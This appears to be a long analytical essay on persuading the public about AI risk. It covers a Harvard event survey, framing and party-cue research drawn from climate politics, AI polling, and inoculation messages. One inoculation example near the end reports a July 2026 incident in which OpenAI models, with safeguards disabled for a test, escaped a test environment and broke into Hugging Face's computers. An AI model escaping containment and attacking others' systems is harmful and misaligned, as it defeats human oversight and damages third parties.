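The Harvard event on extinction risk gave people more time with the subject than any of these chatbots did. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections collected from colleagues. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed a survey both before and after.

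*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look larger than it was. Attendees chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. If each answer counts as the middle of its range, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 respondents, 54 gave the same answer before and after the event.

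| How much people had heard before | Number of people | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own description | 10 | −4 points |

The pattern fits other evidence that people learn most from a message when the subject is new to them. But the fall among self-described experts is based on only two people, so it may be due to chance.

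The attendees were self-selected, and the half who completed both surveys may have been more enthusiastic than the rest. Forty people answered only the first survey, perhaps because some were unimpressed and left. Without a control group, nobody can separate the effect of the arguments from the pressure to agree with a speaker who has just spent an hour making his case. Soares and Kestin also wrote up the results themselves, though they acknowledge most of these problems.

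There was no follow-up either. If the change faded as fast as the chatbots' effects did, the average rise of 6 points would shrink to 2 or 3 after a month.

Even a lasting rise would not show that people understood AI risk better. The survey did not test whether attendees could explain why an AI system might resist correction or state the best objection to that argument. It also told them to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference, so someone who expects strict regulation could answer 70% and still think catastrophe is unlikely.

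Before the event, newcomers and people who knew the subject well gave similar estimates. Afterwards, the newcomers' estimates tended to be higher. They moved closer to the truth if Soares is right about the danger, but further from it if the better-informed attendees were right to keep their estimates. Those who had heard only a little about the subject also became much more confident in their answers, which could come from learning a lot in an hour or from hearing one persuasive speaker.

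A university could run a better test at almost no extra cost by holding the event twice, a month apart, and randomly assigning people to one of the evenings. Just before the second evening, it should ask everyone to explain in their own words the argument for extinction risk and the strongest reply to it. Those who had not yet attended would be the control group, and the others' answers would show what had lasted a month.

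### Choosing between an advertisement, a conversation and a chatbot

The table compares the three methods. Its costs are the earlier estimates for persuading one voter, which depend heavily on how much of the effect measured in experiments remains in ordinary life.

| | Short advertisement | Ten-minute conversation with a person | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Millions, though many barely watch | Small: in Miami, 501 of 1,825 people came to the door | Large in theory, but few people choose to talk to one about politics |
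| Durability | From nothing to about two-fifths of the effect after a month or so | Three months for prejudice in Miami | A third to two-fifths after a month; at least two months for conspiracy beliefs |
| Accuracy | The campaign can check every word first | Depends on the volunteer's training | New claims in every conversation, some of them false |
| Cost | $7 to $100 | No comparable estimate, but a great deal of people's time | About $50 to several thousand dollars |

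If a volunteer manages six conversations in an evening, reaching 10,000 people takes about 1,700 volunteer evenings. Such conversations make little sense for a national campaign, but they could work for a council vote on a data centre, or for a church whose members already meet every week.

Most organisations will do best with a short video, because it can reach the most people and its content can be carefully checked beforehand. They can use the video to invite interested viewers to ask questions at a public meeting or through a chatbot. Only a small share will accept, and many of them will already be worried. The organisers should record the questions, because one that keeps coming up usually means the video has left something out.

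## Preparing for opposing campaigns and party division

Most persuasion experiments show people one message and no opposing one. Outside an experiment, someone who watches the engineer's video about shutdown tests may see an advertisement the next day warning that safety rules will let China win. She may also learn which party supports the rules. A good opposing argument can cancel a message's effect, and once voters connect an issue with one party, many stop judging the arguments apart from the party.

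### When people hear both sides

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman ran the best-known experiments on competing frames. For *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), they asked people to rate arguments for and against limiting a city's growth. People rated protecting open space as a strong argument in favour, the economic cost as a strong argument against, and the claim that voters didn't know enough to decide such matters as a weak one. Chong and Druckman then showed different combinations of these arguments to other participants.

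Strong arguments on opposite sides roughly cancelled each other out, which may also be why mixed texts moved fewer people in the Brexit experiment. The strength of an argument mattered more than how often people read it. A weak argument could backfire when people read it alongside a strong one from the other side.

In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman separated opposing messages by days or weeks. Most people then gave more weight to the latest message, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who thought carefully about each message as they read it gave more weight to the first.

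The participants in these experiments read whatever the researchers gave them. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012), in *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, let people choose their own reading about health care policy, and the results were very different. People tended to stick with the first frame they saw and reject later ones. An AI campaign therefore has reason to reach interested people early, and everyone else again shortly before a decision.

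A real campaign exposes voters to both sides for weeks. *Campaigns do matter* (Beach, Fenger and Senninger, 2025) studied the effect of this exposure in Denmark, which voted on 1 June 2022 on whether to end its exemption from the European Union's defence policy. The government had announced the referendum that March, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, and few voters had heard the arguments before. The researchers surveyed 3,295 people in late April and a separate but similar group of 3,254 in the last 12 days of the campaign. In each survey, four groups read one argument each, about the benefits of ending the exemption, the harms of ending it, the benefits of keeping it, or the harms of keeping it. A control group read none.

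In April, a warning about the harm of keeping the exemption raised support for ending it by 5.7 points. A warning about the harm of ending it lowered support by 4.7 points, though this drop could be due to chance. The two arguments about benefits had no clear effect. By late May, none of the four arguments had a clear effect on voters as a whole.

This evidence is tentative. With about 650 people per group, the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect was 8 points by the formula for testing a message, though Beach and colleagues put it at 5.5. When they compared the two rounds directly, only the warning about ending the exemption had clearly lost force. That text raised the prospect of an EU army, which experts had publicly dismissed during the campaign. More educated voters who read it in late May were 11.3 points more likely than the control group to support ending the exemption,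 the opposite of what the text argued for. The poor argument may have turned them against the side making it, as Chong and Druckman's results would suggest, but this is one subgroup and the result may be due to chance.

The campaign does seem to have informed people. In a separate survey that questioned the same voters twice, the share who felt they knew enough to decide rose from 45% in April to 67% just after the vote. Their votes also came to match their general opinion of the EU more closely. Danes had held those opinions for years. Most Americans have no long-held opinion about AI inspections, so in a country as divided as the United States, many may turn to their party instead.

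### How climate change became a party issue

Republicans and Democrats held similar beliefs about climate change before the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on cutting emissions. The gap between the parties in the share who worried about it a great deal grew from 14 percentage points in 2000 to 49 in 2017, according to *Unbalanced*, a Breakthrough Institute essay by the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula. They think much of this change is explained by party cues, which are signals that a party or its leaders hold a position. Supporters tend to adopt that position, and opponents may reject it because of who holds it.

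Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, tracked climate scepticism from 1986 to 2014 through nearly 200 opinion polls. They used software to measure how often politicians from each party appeared in climate news. When Democratic politicians appeared more often, scepticism among Republicans tended to rise afterwards. In an experiment with 3,000 Americans, Republicans who saw Democratic politicians endorse climate science expressed more doubt about it.

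The news counts in their essay help explain why they emphasise Democrats. At times, more than half of climate stories mentioned Democratic politicians, while Republicans later appeared in fewer than 10%. At least 90% of the Democrats' messages supported climate science or climate policy. Republican messages were more mixed, and fewer than 20% cast doubt on the science during George W. Bush's presidency. Three-quarters of Republicans disliked Al Gore, the former Democratic vice president who released a climate documentary in 2006 and appeared in more than half of Fox News's climate stories the next year.

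This evidence has limits. Democratic speeches and Republican doubts may both have increased because Congress was considering expensive climate laws. The experiment avoids that problem, but Merkley and Stecula recruited participants through a website for small paid tasks, and an immediate reaction to one message can't explain a gap that grew over two decades.

Many historians and journalists instead blame organised campaigns to spread doubt. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argued that industry groups, conservative think tanks and a few contrarian scientists misled the public, helped by reporters who gave both sides equal space. The literature review *Climate change denial skepticism* traces denial back to conservative organisations and the energy industry in the mid-20th century. It also describes how denial became part of some people's political and religious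 identities.

Merkley and Stecula reply that people who denied climate science appeared in no more than 25% of climate news articles between 1984 and 2014. But a quarter is a lot for a view that nearly all climate scientists reject. In the experiments that Rode and colleagues combined, messages spreading doubt also had larger effects than messages supporting the science. The Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, which introduces a response by the climate campaigner George Marshall, similarly says that a confident performer with a good story will persuade more people than a nervous scientist full of caveats.

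The two explanations are compatible. Merkley and Stecula accept that the denial campaign may have influenced Republican politicians, who could then have influenced their voters. In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, Tesler (2017) found that following the news was strongly associated with climate scepticism among conservatives, but not with their views on evolution. This suggests that their doubts about the climate came from political debate rather than a general distrust of science, though it doesn't show which politicians were responsible.

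Under either explanation, a campaign takes a risk when it lets one party's politicians become its public face. Recruiting respected people from both parties reduces that risk, and the climate videos show that conservative speakers can reach Republicans. But the risk also grows if the campaign succeeds, because once AI is a top issue for voters, both parties will have more reason to take a position on it, and they may take opposite ones.

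### Whether AI is going the same way

American voters had not divided along party lines over AI by 2025. In a Pew survey that year, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In a Gallup survey the same year, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development. This 9-point gap is smaller than the party gap in worry about climate change in 2000, although the questions are too different for a close comparison.

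Polls from early 2026 suggest that support remained broad. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* describes surveys of 3,969 likely voters in eight states with competitive Senate races and 2,830 in ten closely contested House districts. In both surveys, 81% preferred guardrails on AI, while 6% in the states and 8% in the districts preferred no regulation. The institute reports agreement across party lines, but its announcement gives no figures for each party, so there could still be a considerable gap between them. For example, if each party made up 40% of the sample and independents matched the average, 91% support among Democrats and 71% among Republicans would still give 81% overall.

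The parties differ more over whom they trust. In 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats told Pew they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. A Republican was president, which probably explains much of the difference.

Politicians haven't divided cleanly along party lines either. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a measure that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. Senator Hawley, a Republican, accuses AI companies of harming workers, while the Republican White House has tried to limit state AI laws. Republican voters who look to party leaders for guidance on AI therefore get contradictory answers.

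Both sides also raised large sums for the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants a single national policy instead of separate state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, led by a former Republican congressman and a former Democratic one, supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's advocacy group in February 2026. These figures are commitments and donations, not the amounts each side eventually spent.

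The two networks set out to support candidates from both parties, which may have slowed the division. Their advertisements may also have done little to change what voters think about AI. Leading the Future follows the model of Fairshake, a committee funded by cryptocurrency companies, and most of Fairshake's 2024 advertisements didn't mention cryptocurrency. Such spending can still influence politicians, who don't want to be targeted next. If it changes what party leaders say about AI, their voters may change their views too.

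### The case against new AI rules

David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" in October 2025, more than a year before he dismissed Amodei's slowdown plan in the same terms. Anthropic's $20 million donation makes the accusation easier to believe.

Anthropic may be sincere about the danger and still favour rules that suit it, so people have to examine each law. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, which Anthropic supported, places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it seems poorly suited to shutting out start-ups. A campaigner for inspections can answer Sacks by saying which companies would pay for them and which would be exempt.

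Opponents of regulation also have stronger arguments, which don't depend on anyone's motives. One of them might say:

> AI could help us cure diseases and make everyone richer, so people will also die if we delay it. We don't know enough about future AI to write good rules for it. Laws written in 2023 and 2024 singled out models that took a lot of computing power to train, and developers soon found other ways to make models more capable. Rules meant to restrain big companies will protect them, because they can afford lawyers to handle 50 sets of state rules and start-ups can't. Fraud and hacking are already illegal. If America slows down and China doesn't, the most powerful AI will belong to an authoritarian government. We should punish people who cause harm, and write new laws when we can see what the old ones miss.

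The last sentence is the weakest part, because waiting to see what goes wrong can work for fraud but not for a loss of control that nobody can reverse. The harm from delay is a better argument, because people die when a useful medicine arrives a year late. A campaigner should say how long an inspection would take, what it would cost, and why the protection is worth the wait.

### Answering a misleading argument in advance

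Inoculation means warning people about a misleading argument and answering it before they hear it. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines, which prepare the body for an infection by exposing it to a weakened form. Inoculation has four steps.

1. The speaker warns people that someone may try to mislead them.
2. The speaker briefly describes the misleading argument.
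3. The speaker explains what is wrong with it.
4. When people meet the full argument later, they already have an answer.

*Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017), by van der Linden and three colleagues, tested this on 2,167 Americans. Some saw the 97% message, and some saw a misleading petition claiming that more than 31,000 American scientists reject the idea that humans are causing climate change. Others saw both, with or without an inoculation. The table shows how much each group's estimate of scientific agreement changed.

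| What people saw | Change in estimate |
|---|---|
| 97% message | +20 points |
| Petition | −9 points |
| Both | About 0 |
| Both, with a general warning about misleading tactics | +6.5 points |
| Both, with a detailed answer to the petition | +13 points |

Among people who saw both messages, the petition cancelled the whole gain from the consensus message, although adding the two effects together would have predicted an 11-point rise in their estimates. The detailed answer, which mentioned that fewer than 1% of the signatories had a background in climate science, preserved about two-thirds of that gain. A message that combined consensus with inoculation later did best in the megastudy of ten climate messages.

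Inoculation has had smaller effects on political rumours. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,432 registered voters shortly before the 2024 presidential election. They randomly assigned people to receive either AI-written answers to rumours about non-citizen voting or faulty voter lists, or material on a neutral topic. Most got the material from a chatbot and the rest from an article. Everyone then read real articles promoting the rumours. About a week later, after the election, 4,385 answered the survey questions again.

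| Outcome, on a scale from 0 to 10 | Effect immediately | Effect about a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the rumours the material answered | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Belief in rumours on the other topic | −0.48 | −0.44 |
| Confidence in the national vote count | +0.16 | +0.08 |

After a week, about 60% of the effect on the targeted rumours remained, but the gain in confidence had shrunk so much that it could be due to chance. Republicans became far more confident in the count once their candidate had won, a change several times larger than the effect of the inoculation. An AI campaign might likewise correct a false claim about a shutdown test without giving people lasting confidence in regulators.

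The effect on the other topic is surprisingly large. Perhaps the articles promoting the targeted rumours undid some of the protection against them. Linegar and colleagues also found that articles countering the rumours reduced belief in them about as well as chatbots did, though too few people read one to rule out a small difference.

The participants encountered the rumours minutes after the warning, whereas most people would encounter a misleading argument about AI days or weeks later. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens et al., 2025) reports five experiments, with 11,759 people, on how long inoculation lasts. Texts and videos could still be effective after a month, while the effect of games wore off faster. Reminders helped, so a campaign that expects a particular argument should repeat its answer shortly before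 a vote.

Inoculation might also make people suspicious of arguments they ought to take seriously. Opponents of regulation deserve a proper reply to their point about delay, not a warning that someone is about to trick the audience. A campaign should use inoculation only against claims it can show to be misleading, including claims from its own side. The first of these messages answers a claim that opponents of regulation make:

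> You may hear that warnings about AI are just a trick by big companies to get rules that hurt their rivals. It makes sense to ask who would gain from a rule. But researchers who don't work for any AI company have given similar warnings, and a company can profit from a warning that is true. You can judge a new law by what it requires and which companies it covers.

The second answers an exaggeration by people who want regulation:

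> You may hear that AI has already escaped human control. People who say this may point to July 2026, when OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into another company's computers. That incident was real and serious, but OpenAI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test, and the damage was limited. Experts disagree about whether a future AI system could escape in a way nobody could reverse.

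Both messages accept what is true in the claim before answering the rest. Nobody has tested them, but a campaign could do so by showing people a message, then the misleading claim, and then asking whether they believe the claim's false part and its true part. If people who read the second message start to doubt that the attack on Hugging Face happened, the message has replaced one false belief with another.

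### Early signs of division by party

The most obvious sign of party division would be a growing gap between Republicans' and Democrats' answers to the same question, asked year after year. Small polls can't measure this well. If a poll of 1,000 people includes 350 from each party, the margin of error is about 7 points for the gap between them, and about 10 points for a change in the gap between two such polls. A gap that grows from 9 points to 14 could therefore be noise, unless several polls show the same thing.

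The gap might appear first among people who follow political news closely, since they hear the most from party leaders. Pollsters can look for it by reporting results separately for people who follow political news closely and people who don't.

News coverage may change before the polls do. The University of Michigan's *Polarization of climate change news is no hoax* describes a study of climate articles in which the language near mentions of Republicans grew more different over time from the language near mentions of Democrats. Researchers could measure the same thing in articles about AI and count how often they quote politicians instead of scientists. Close votes along party lines in Congress would be another sign of division, especially after the 99 to 1 vote of 2025.

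An experiment can show how strongly people already respond to party cues on AI. Researchers could describe the same inspection law to three randomly assigned groups, telling one that Democratic leaders support it, another that Republican leaders do, and the third nothing about either party's position. If Republicans' support drops sharply when they hear that Democratic leaders favour the law, a campaign should avoid launching it with Democrats alone.

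The worst sign for public understanding would be disagreement between the parties about documented events. Republicans and Democrats can reasonably disagree about whether the attack on Hugging Face justifies a new law. But if one party's supporters stop believing the attack happened, the campaign needs someone they trust to show them the evidence. OpenAI's own admission would be a good place to start.
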